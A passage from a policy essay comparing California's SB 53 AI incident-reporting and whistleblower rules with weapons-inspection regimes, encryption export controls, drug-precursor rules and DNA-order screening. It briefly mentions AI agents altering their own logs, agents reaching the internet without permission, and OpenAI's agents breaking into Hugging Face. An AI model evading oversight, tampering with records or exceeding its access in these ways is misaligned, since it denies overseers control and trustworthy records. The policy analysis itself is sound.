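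Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53's success depends partly on the state's ability to sort and interpret these reports. They hope that evidence from the reports will spare governments from having to choose between acting early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting too long. The incident duty did not help in this way with the most important incident of its first year, and the Carnegie team concludes that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious events. The team also wants a stronger system of outside evaluation. One of its members has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, a small sign that the state is hiring people who can interpret the reports.

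Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Expert readers also need reliable evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that none of the three state laws specifies how developers must investigate an incident or what records they must keep. This omission matters more when the AI agents under investigation have altered their own logs.

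California has begun to address verification, though slowly. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two laws that the legislature passed in August. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In his September order, Governor Newsom asked agencies for recommendations by 16 November on compulsory verification and wider incident reporting. Moses had not yet seen them when he wrote.

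### What an employee can report

If a company does not report a problem, the state may have to learn of it from an employee. SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as the first state law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, forbids a developer to punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has broken the law. It also protects covered employees who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter.

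A contractor who monitors the agents is not covered, and neither is an employee whose job does not involve such risks. The narrow definition of an incident also weakens protection for the people the law does cover. For example, a safety researcher might notice in June that agents have reached the internet without permission. If nobody is hurt, the company may have no duty to report the escape and may break no law by keeping quiet. To rely on SB 53, the researcher would need good grounds for thinking that the escape posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and lawyers disagree on a similar question about Hugging Face. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every department, but it protects people who report suspected violations of the law, and the company's silence may be legal. A wider reporting duty would therefore protect more whistleblowers, even if the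 whistleblower provisions stayed the same.

### What the 2027 summaries can reveal

The number of incident reports that California has received is not public, and it is not known whether any of the confidential risk summaries has led an official to act. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, and the attorney general must start publishing similar summaries of whistleblowers' reports.

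These documents will answer only some of the open questions. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, serious events fell outside the definition, or developers failed to report them. If it lists one or two, the office will have to describe them vaguely, because few companies are large enough to be likely candidates, so a detailed description could identify the developer.

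## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: declarations, inspections and hidden programmes

Weapons inspectors have spent decades trying to tell whether governments that declare nothing are hiding weapons programmes. Treaties require governments to declare their nuclear material and parts of their chemical industries, and negotiators spent six years trying to add a similar duty to the treaty on biological weapons. Several governments made false declarations, so their cases are a good test of the claim that reporting duties constrain only those who report honestly.

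### Iraq's second nuclear programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows most of its members to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Each of these countries declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check the declaration. Their checks, known as safeguards, resemble an audit of a warehouse. For each plant and period they calculate

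material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 110 and has 309 left. One kilogram is missing. It may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms for a first bomb, so a one-kilogram gap would cause little alarm. Larger plants are harder to check. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures them to within 0.5 per cent, the uncertainty is 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

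The method has worked well for material that governments declare. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history of the system, found no significant diversion of such material under an NPT safeguards agreement. But the history distinguishes a correct declaration, in which inspectors can account for everything listed, from a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Until 1991 the IAEA checked almost exclusively for correctness.

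Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites. After its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret weapons programme. Iraq had done some of the work in buildings next to those the IAEA had been visiting. The rules then limited routine inspections to agreed points inside declared facilities. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments regarded such a request as confrontational and expected compelling evidence first, which was hard to get without access.

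Other gaps let a country do much of the preparatory work without breaking the rules. It didn't have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could finish the building in secret. It could make and test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without telling the IAEA as long as they contained no uranium. It didn't have to report imports of specialised equipment either, and Iraq imported a great deal. The IAEA closed the first of these gaps in 1992 by requiring design information much earlier. California's AI law has a similar timing problem, since developers' public reports aren't due until release.

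### Looking for undeclared material

In 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions. In 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, relying partly on information from outside its own inspections. Rosenthal and colleagues consider it important that the agency's governing board accepted the use of such information. North Korea refused the inspection, announced that it would leave the treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

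North Korea's false declaration helped the inspectors because it included a specific claim that they could check against their samples. If the country had declared nothing, they would have had less to test. But catching the lie did not stop the programme, because the IAEA could only refer the matter to governments that disagreed about what to do.

The IAEA concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that verification "must also focus on possible undeclared material and activities". In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a country can accept on top of its existing safeguards. The IAEA describes the protocol's purpose as "broader access to information and locations".

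Under the protocol, countries declare much more, including their uranium mines (Congressional Research Service, 2017), nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Export reports are especially useful because they come from the seller's government, which may have no reason to protect the buyer. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site and can ask to visit other places to resolve a question about the declaration. They must give at least 24 hours' notice for undeclared sites, but two hours can be enough for some inspections of declared ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

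The protocol also extended environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory then tests for traces of nuclear material. Enrichment leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, so inspectors can find evidence that contradicts a declaration even after the equipment has been removed.

Negotiators limited the IAEA's Additional Protocol to win support for it. Countries routinely report exports of specialised equipment but not imports, and the lists of equipment to report omit dual-use items. The protocol is also voluntary. By March 2009, 90 members of the NPT had brought one into force, but Iran, Egypt, Brazil and three other countries with more than one nuclear facility had not.

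Iran's case shows how different sources of evidence can work together. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet accepted the new deadline for design information, and argued that under the old 180-day rule it had no duty to declare the plant. The next year, inspectors' swabs found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran's account of its work did not explain. The inspectors failed more clearly in Libya, where they missed purchases of centrifuges for a bomb programme until the government admitted to them in December 2003. American and British intelligence agencies had been tracking Libya's suppliers before then.

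Nuclear declarations gave inspectors a baseline of what should be there, so they could notice anything odd. Uranium and enrichment equipment are also *chokepoints*, scarce inputs that outsiders can track to monitor a technology. Neither the declarations nor the chokepoints were enough without a source of information that the suspected government did not control.

### Chemical declarations and their thresholds

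The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover many more factories. It divides the most important chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by danger and civilian use. Sarin is in Schedule 1 because it has almost no peaceful use. Phosgene, used as a poison gas in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because factories now use it to make plastics. A plant must declare its work with a chemical if the amount it handles in a year exceeds a threshold, which is lowest for the most dangerous chemicals.

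The British academics Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, collected the convention's early inspection figures.

| Type of chemical | Yearly quantity that triggers a declaration | Sites open to inspection, 2000 estimate | Inspections planned for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: agents such as sarin | 100 grams in total | 35 | 25 |
| Schedule 2: less common toxic chemicals and ingredients | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 178 | 67 |
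| Schedule 3: chemicals with large civilian markets | 30 tonnes | 429 | 34 |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some | 5,500 | 6 |

In 2000 inspectors had only just begun to visit sites in the last group, and they have since visited many more. But in a country with a large chemical industry, they are still unlikely to visit any particular plant in a given year. For the last two groups combined, the convention limits yearly inspections in a country to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. The limit is therefore eight inspections a year for a country with 100 such sites and 20 for a country with 1,000, where each plant would be inspected on average no more than once every 50 years.

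The rising thresholds are a sensible feature that most AI laws lack. California applies one compute threshold to every frontier model, whatever its purpose. President Biden's order came closer to the chemical approach because it set a much lower threshold for biological models.

Critics of reporting duties could point out that a factory able to make a listed chemical needn't declare anything if it doesn't make the chemical, so a government planning a secret programme could use such a factory. To address this, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse, but three quarters of the convention's executive council can vote to stop the inspection.

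No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and might have to reveal how it had learned of the site. The power to demand an inspection may still have deterred cheating, but there is no good way to tell. An emergency power in an AI law, such as the reserve powers in the bills before Congress, could go unused for similar reasons.

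When governments are honest, declarations have the more modest benefit of settling doubts. Pearson and colleagues quote John Gee, then deputy head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention. He said in 1999 that governments had known about each other's chemical activities only from press reports and intelligence estimates before the declarations, and that the declarations had answered many of their questions.

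### Syria's missing bombs

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared 27 factories for making chemical weapons and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 factories, and other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014.

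The declaration was nevertheless false. Inspectors compared it with samples, interviews and documents, and listed 26 unresolved problems, some involving large quantities of possible warfare agents and munitions. By May 2026 they had resolved seven. In July 2020 the OPCW's council told Syria to declare, within 90 days, where it had made and stored the weapons it had used against its own people in three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending some of its rights under the convention.

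The deadlock ended only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors visit suspected sites, arranged interviews with former weapons experts, and handed over 34 boxes of documents in January 2026 and more than 7,500 further pages in March. The OPCW had information on over 100 locations that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, compared with the 26 that Assad's government had declared. In May a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the findings "a momentous discovery" in a briefing reported in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

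Problems remained despite the inspectors' access. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location Syria had reported to the inspectors, and the army opened an investigation. But in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the newly discovered bombs, its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). They were the first such weapons Syria had destroyed since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

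Both sides of the argument about reporting can use this case. Assad's declaration was dishonest, yet it led to the destruction of a large arsenal, and inspectors kept asking questions about its inconsistencies for twelve years. But although the inspectors knew that something was missing, they couldn't find the bombs until the government fell.

An American state is better placed to check a company's reports than inspectors were to check the declarations of Syria, a sovereign state with Russia's protection in the Security Council. California can subpoena a developer, as Attorney General Bonta did with OpenAI, and can ask a court to punish it for disobeying. If California had evidence that a developer's report was false, it could act without waiting for a change in the company's leadership. Syria is a much closer comparison for a foreign government's AI programme.

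Groups that never declare anything are a different problem. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies, built its own plant and made sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. The chemical convention was not yet in force, but a duty to declare would hardly have stopped the cult. Police did not raid its compound until after the attack, although neighbours had complained of fumes and police had found traces of sarin's by-products in the soil nearby months earlier.

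### The biological protocol that America rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no verification measures, as the Arms Control Association notes. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would let them check on each other. By 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise that would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, made further visits to clear up ambiguities, and investigated suspected violations.

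The United States rejected the text of the biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001, although more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had supported it as a basis for agreement. The US negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), and some closely resemble the current argument against AI reporting duties.

Mahley thought the chemical convention was the wrong model for biological weapons. Only a limited number of factories make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors find an undeclared factory of this kind, that alone is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley counted thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant facilities in the United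 States, and they kept changing. Any declaration would therefore leave most of them out, and a violator could work in one that had no duty to declare.

Random visits would then reach only a sample of this partial list. Mahley called the result "twice-removed randomness" and expected most visits to take place in countries unlikely to have weapons programmes. The visits would also put honest companies' trade secrets at risk. An inspector could infer from a factory's layout how it produced a drug more cheaply than its rivals, and could estimate its sales from its capacity. If a company used its right to hide sensitive equipment, a hostile government could treat the secrecy as evidence of guilt. Mahley worried even more about American research on defences against biological weapons. Declaring all of it would help an attacker, but any exemption would let a violator hide weapons work in undeclared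 research.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the United States had compared the protocol with perfect verification instead of the existing convention, which had no compulsory declarations or inspections. They also disputed the numbers, arguing that the protocol would cover only the most relevant facilities. National surveys had found about 40 of these in Italy, 30 to 50 in Canada and 50 in the five Nordic countries combined. If there were 2,500 worldwide, inspectors would visit about 90 of them, or 3.6 per cent, at random each year. That rate was less than half the one planned for Schedule 3 chemical plants, but far higher than the 0.1 per cent planned for ordinary organic chemical plants.

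Their sharpest point was that the United States had been inconsistent. It had persuaded the other negotiators to exempt some of its biodefence and production facilities, then objected that the declarations would be incomplete. It had also proposed in 1994 that the protocol include compulsory measures and short-notice visits. Other Americans shared their view of the protocol's value. A witness named Leonard told a House hearing that the protocol had clear imperfections but that completing it would still enhance American security, according to the State Department's introduction to Mahley's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

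Mahley and his critics disagreed partly because he asked whether the protocol would catch or deter a violator, while they asked whether it would leave governments better informed. He was probably right that it would seldom have found a secret laboratory, because an undeclared laboratory would have looked much like thousands of lawful ones. Investigations could have reached one, but only after somebody suspected it, and Pearson and colleagues themselves expected investigations to be extremely rare. His critics were right that this is a weak objection to a measure that would also have reduced false suspicions, provided that it protected secrets well enough. The case for or against the protocol depended on that condition, which was never tested.

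The talks ended in August 2001. The Acronym Institute (2001) reports that the negotiators could not agree on a final report. The United States was one obstacle, and another was that some other governments wanted export controls abolished in return for the protocol. Weeks later, somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five Americans. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Random visits would be unlikely to catch one employee acting alone, but the case was a reminder that a reputable facility can be the source of the danger.

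Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on compliance and verification in 2022. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. Members have still not agreed on an inspection system. Some controls have developed outside the treaty, such as the screening of DNA orders.

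### Could inspectors see an AI programme?

Koonin argues that AI training is hard to verify because, unlike a nuclear programme, it leaves no distinctive trace. He considers even biological weapons easier to detect, partly because a country preparing to use them might have to test them on many animals or vaccinate its own population, which could attract attention.

Haydn Belfield (2024) takes almost the opposite view in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He argues that frontier training depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and on a chip supply even more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He therefore thinks an international agency could focus on five to ten companies.

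How visible a training run is depends on its size. The earlier example of a run at California's threshold used 30,000 chips for 96 days. If each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, and servers and cooling double that, the site needs

30,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 42 megawatts

or about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes use. That is hard to hide from the local power company. Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest run could be 2,000 times bigger and need five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. A satellite can photograph such a site while builders are still laying the foundations.

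Outsiders already use physical evidence to check on AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates the power of large data centres from satellite images and construction permits. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group that opposed xAI's use of gas turbines in Memphis, photographed the company's data centre from the air with a thermal camera. It counted 33 turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The group was investigating air pollution rather than dangerous models, but it found equipment missing from the company's permit applications.

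Smaller training runs need much less hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matches GPT-5, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. At the same speed and over the same 96 days, that requires about 1,750 chips and 2.5 megawatts, which would take up a small part of an ordinary commercial data centre. Koonin's example, a model with 70 billion parameters, needs a run of about the same size, so he is right about that case. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites. The first has partly happened.

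A photograph of even a giant site shows how much computing a company could do there, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both. An inspector would need records from inside the site to tell the difference. Belfield suggests that operators give auditors anonymised reports on how they use their chips, followed eventually by inspections. The auditors could then account for chip-hours much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium.

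Suppose a company has 30,000 chips for 96 days, or 69 million chip-hours. It reports spending 55 million on training a declared model and 10 million on serving customers, which leaves 4 million unaccounted for. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the missing hours amount to

4 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The gap is only 6 per cent of the total chip-hours, but it is enough to train another Kimi K2.5, and a company could easily blame it on repairs and idle machines. Chip-hour accounts could therefore expose a secretly trained frontier model, but they would have to be very accurate to expose one on par with a good open-weight model.

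The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model has been trained. Inspectors who count the plutonium in a warehouse can detect that a kilogram is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Whoever receives the copy can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Inspectors can hope to monitor where the largest models come from, but not to keep an inventory of every copy.

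A model in use can leave other evidence, though. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim's records served much like an inspector's swab, because they came from outside the developer's control and investigators could compare them with the developer's account. California's law makes little use of such evidence, since the state has no routine way to compare victims' findings with developers' declarations.

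## Encryption, precursor chemicals and DNA synthesis: controlling what many can supply

In the 1990s a competent programmer in almost any country could write strong encryption software, whereas few organisations can enrich uranium. The evasion argument is most persuasive for technologies that many can supply, because a buyer who dislikes one government's rules can go to a supplier elsewhere. American officials have nevertheless tried to control encryption, the ingredients of methamphetamine and synthetic DNA. In June 2026 they briefly did the same with two AI models.

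### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. To try every key of a given length, it needed

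2^40 ÷ (9 × 10^10) ≈ 12 seconds for a 40-bit key

2^56 ÷ (9 × 10^10) ≈ 9 days for a 56-bit key

It would have needed about 10^20 years to break a 128-bit key. The US government could therefore keep foreigners' messages readable by limiting key length in exported products.

Until 1996 the State Department classed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, and companies needed a licence to export them. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, President Bill Clinton then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. It allowed exports with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for adding "recovery" features, which would let officials with legal authority obtain a user's key.

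Americans could buy encryption of any strength at home. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered them a 128-bit version and sold a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke the 40-bit encryption in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers.

The government had particular trouble with free software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case without charges in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not treat books as munitions. Volunteers in Europe later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

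Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in May 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication, partly because officials could refuse permission without effective review by a court. The full court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling never became binding precedent, but a licence requirement for publishing model weights could face a similar challenge.

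Official advisers also favored looser controls. A committee of the National Research Council, chaired by former deputy secretary of state Kenneth Dam, reported in 1996 that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It recommended allowing exports of the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, then the usual American method, and gradually relaxing the other controls without abolishing them.

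*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. The new count includes weak products as well as strong ones. At least 167 products, about a fifth, used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The survey did not measure sales or users, though its count is often quoted as proof that the controls were pointless. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

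They did find some evidence of displacement. Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software and was selling in the United States. Encryption produced a tenth or less of its revenue, so its American rivals had lost much more than encryption sales. Some foreign companies also advertised that buying from Americans meant red tape and weak security.

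### Foreign availability as a legal test

American export law has a name for the problem the survey described. *Foreign availability* is the existence of comparable goods from suppliers outside a control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* set out four conditions that an exporter must meet to have a national-security control lifted on this ground:

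1. The country concerned can actually obtain the item.
2. The source is outside the United States.
3. The quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective.
4. The quality is comparable, in function and performance for example.

The commerce secretary normally has four months to decide. If he agrees with the exporter, he must lift the control or grant the licence unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse. The president can overrule him on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to end the alternative supply.

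This regulation was still on the books in June 2026, but parts of it are out of date. Its list of "controlled countries" includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004, and it rests on the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress repealed in 2018. The replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, states the idea as a general policy. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Statement of policy*, unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective", and the government should limit them to specific security and foreign-policy interests.

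Exporters of encryption could not use the test, because Clinton exempted encryption from the foreign-availability rules when he moved it to the Commerce Department in November 1996. His reasons, reproduced in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), were that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" elsewhere, and that arguing about availability in public or in court could expose classified information. The secretary could still consider foreign products, but did not have to act on them. The industry therefore could not use the 805 products in a legal claim and had to take them to Congress instead. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* notes that Congress heard testimony about them on 10 June 1999, and says the survey "arguably" led to changes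 in the controls.

### What the encryption controls delayed

Clinton's exemption makes more sense if the aim was to delay encryption rather than prevent it. A foreign-availability test measures whether a determined buyer can find an equivalent product, but most people in the 1990s used whatever encryption came with their browser or email program. American companies made the most popular of these programs. Even if every determined buyer turned to a foreign supplier, an intelligence agency could still read a great deal of ordinary traffic.

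Supporters and opponents of the controls both supplied evidence for this view. The Bureau of Export Administration argued that controls could be very effective because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found in 1996 that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Civil liberties groups wanted the controls abolished, and GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by an international coalition of such groups, called them "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and spread of encryption.

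The controls probably delayed everyday encryption by some years, though we can't tell how many from a count of products. They did much less to hinder careful criminals, who could download PGP. They harmed mostly ordinary people abroad, and some of the harm lasted long after the rules changed. In 2015 security researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which left their visitors open to attack.

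In January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licenses for most encryption exports. Once officials had completed a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any strength to any non-government customer outside the embargoed countries, though it then had to report many of its exports. It could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. From October, companies could export most products to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they notified the department. Anyone publishing source code openly, as Bernstein had wanted to do, only had to notify the government.

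Licence applications fell by 37 per cent in the fiscal year 2000. Officials approved 842 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, and refused nine, worth about $3 million. By the end of that year, they had also reviewed 1,077 items with strong encryption under the new rules. They could no longer veto most sales, but they still learned what American companies were selling. Foreign competition had weakened the case for withholding encryption, but officials had just as much reason to learn about Netscape's products, even though the review did not cover those of foreign competitors such as Brokat.

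### When a control hinders defenders

A later attempt to control software did more direct harm to people who protect computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, not including China, that agree on lists of goods to control and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists, aiming to restrict companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, whose products let governments spy on dissidents and journalists.

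The definition covered software that gets around a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. Members agreed to control the products used to create, deliver or direct such software, and the technology for developing it. But a researcher who finds a security flaw often has to write similar code to prove it is real. A researcher in Boston who wanted to warn a German manufacturer about a flaw in its router might need an export licence before sending the details.

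In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed applying the control and received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That autumn Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo contest at which researchers demonstrated flaws in phones, because Japan had already adopted the control and the company could not be sure of handling the licences in time. The department dropped its proposal and reopened talks with the other members. In December 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response, and an American version of the control took effect in March 2022.

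Hacking Team had obtained a broad export licence from the Italian government, which revoked it in 2016 after leaked documents exposed the company's customers. Without the control, Italy would have had no licence to revoke. But for several years the control hindered honest researchers more than the company it was aimed at, mainly because its definition covered a technique that both attackers and defenders use.

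### Two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

Economists can measure displacement better in drug markets than in software, because police and hospitals record prices, purity and admissions every month. In the mid-1990s American producers made much of their methamphetamine from ephedrine, a decongestant. A federal law that took effect in 1994 required distributors of ephedrine tablets to register and keep records. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the ingredients used by illegal laboratories nationwide.

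Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the consequences, mainly in California, in *The War on Drugs*, a 2009 paper.

| Measure | Effect of the 1995 action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
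| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

A temporary effect can still be worth having. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered at a steady rate over 18 months, the number avoided was

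½ × 0.5 × 18 = 4.5 months' worth of admissions

This is only an approximation, since the real recovery was uneven, but closing two companies brought a large benefit. The illegal laboratories would never have registered with anyone, but the law did not have to reach them because it reached the businesses they depended on. Outsiders in AI likewise depend on the well-funded developers whose models they download or copy.

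Other suppliers replaced the two companies because the ingredient was still a common medicine. In the next decade, American states and then Congress restricted sales of cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine, a related drug. In a 2014 study with Matthew Weinberg, Dobkin and Nicosia estimated that the state restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but they found no change in how much methamphetamine people took. Large producers in Mexico supplied the market, and when Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to other ingredients. Having fewer small laboratories still benefited the Americans who lived near them, because the laboratories often caught fire.

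### Rules attached to research money

In biology, American rules left a gap because the government tied them to federal funding. After two research groups made a dangerous strain of bird flu more transmissible between mammals, the government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern" in 2012 and extended it to research institutions in 2014. The policy required reviews of seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 pathogens and toxins. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal funding. This was a serious threat to a university, but a private laboratory that took no federal money had no duty to comply.

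In the best-known case outside the policy, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was thought to be extinct. They published their methods in January 2018. Tonix, a New York company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Critics objected that the publication could help someone recreate smallpox itself.

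The horsepox work fell outside the American policy for three independent reasons. The money was private, the laboratory was abroad, and horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents. Because horsepox was not listed, even an American university with federal grants would not have had to review the experiment. Adding it to the list would have fixed only that gap. A government can avoid the funding gap by regulating the activity itself, as Canada does under a statute that covers work with dangerous human pathogens whoever pays for it.

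The American government has since acknowledged the problem but has not fully solved it. A broader policy on dangerous research, still tied to federal funding, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also told them to develop a strategy within 180 days for dangerous research that receives no federal money, and to propose legislation if existing powers were insufficient. The first deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy.

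### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are better placed than grant officials to notice a privately funded project, because they see what every customer orders, whoever is paying. They began screening orders voluntarily. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who their customers were. The US government published voluntary guidance the following year. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

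Screening costs money and may delay an innocent order while an expert looks into a false alarm. A supplier outside the consortium can avoid both and offer lower prices or faster delivery. This is Goodhart's boundary problem again. The 20 per cent outside the consortium matters more than its size suggests, because customers with something to hide have the strongest reason to choose a company that doesn't screen. Screening by the other 80 per cent still helps against people who are careless or don't know which companies screen, and it produces records that investigators can use later.

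In 2024, following President Biden's order on AI, the White House tried to influence DNA suppliers through their customers. Its framework would have required researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. Foreign companies selling to American universities would have had to screen too, even though the United States could not inspect them. Private buyers could still use companies that did not screen. The requirement was about to take full effect when President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed.

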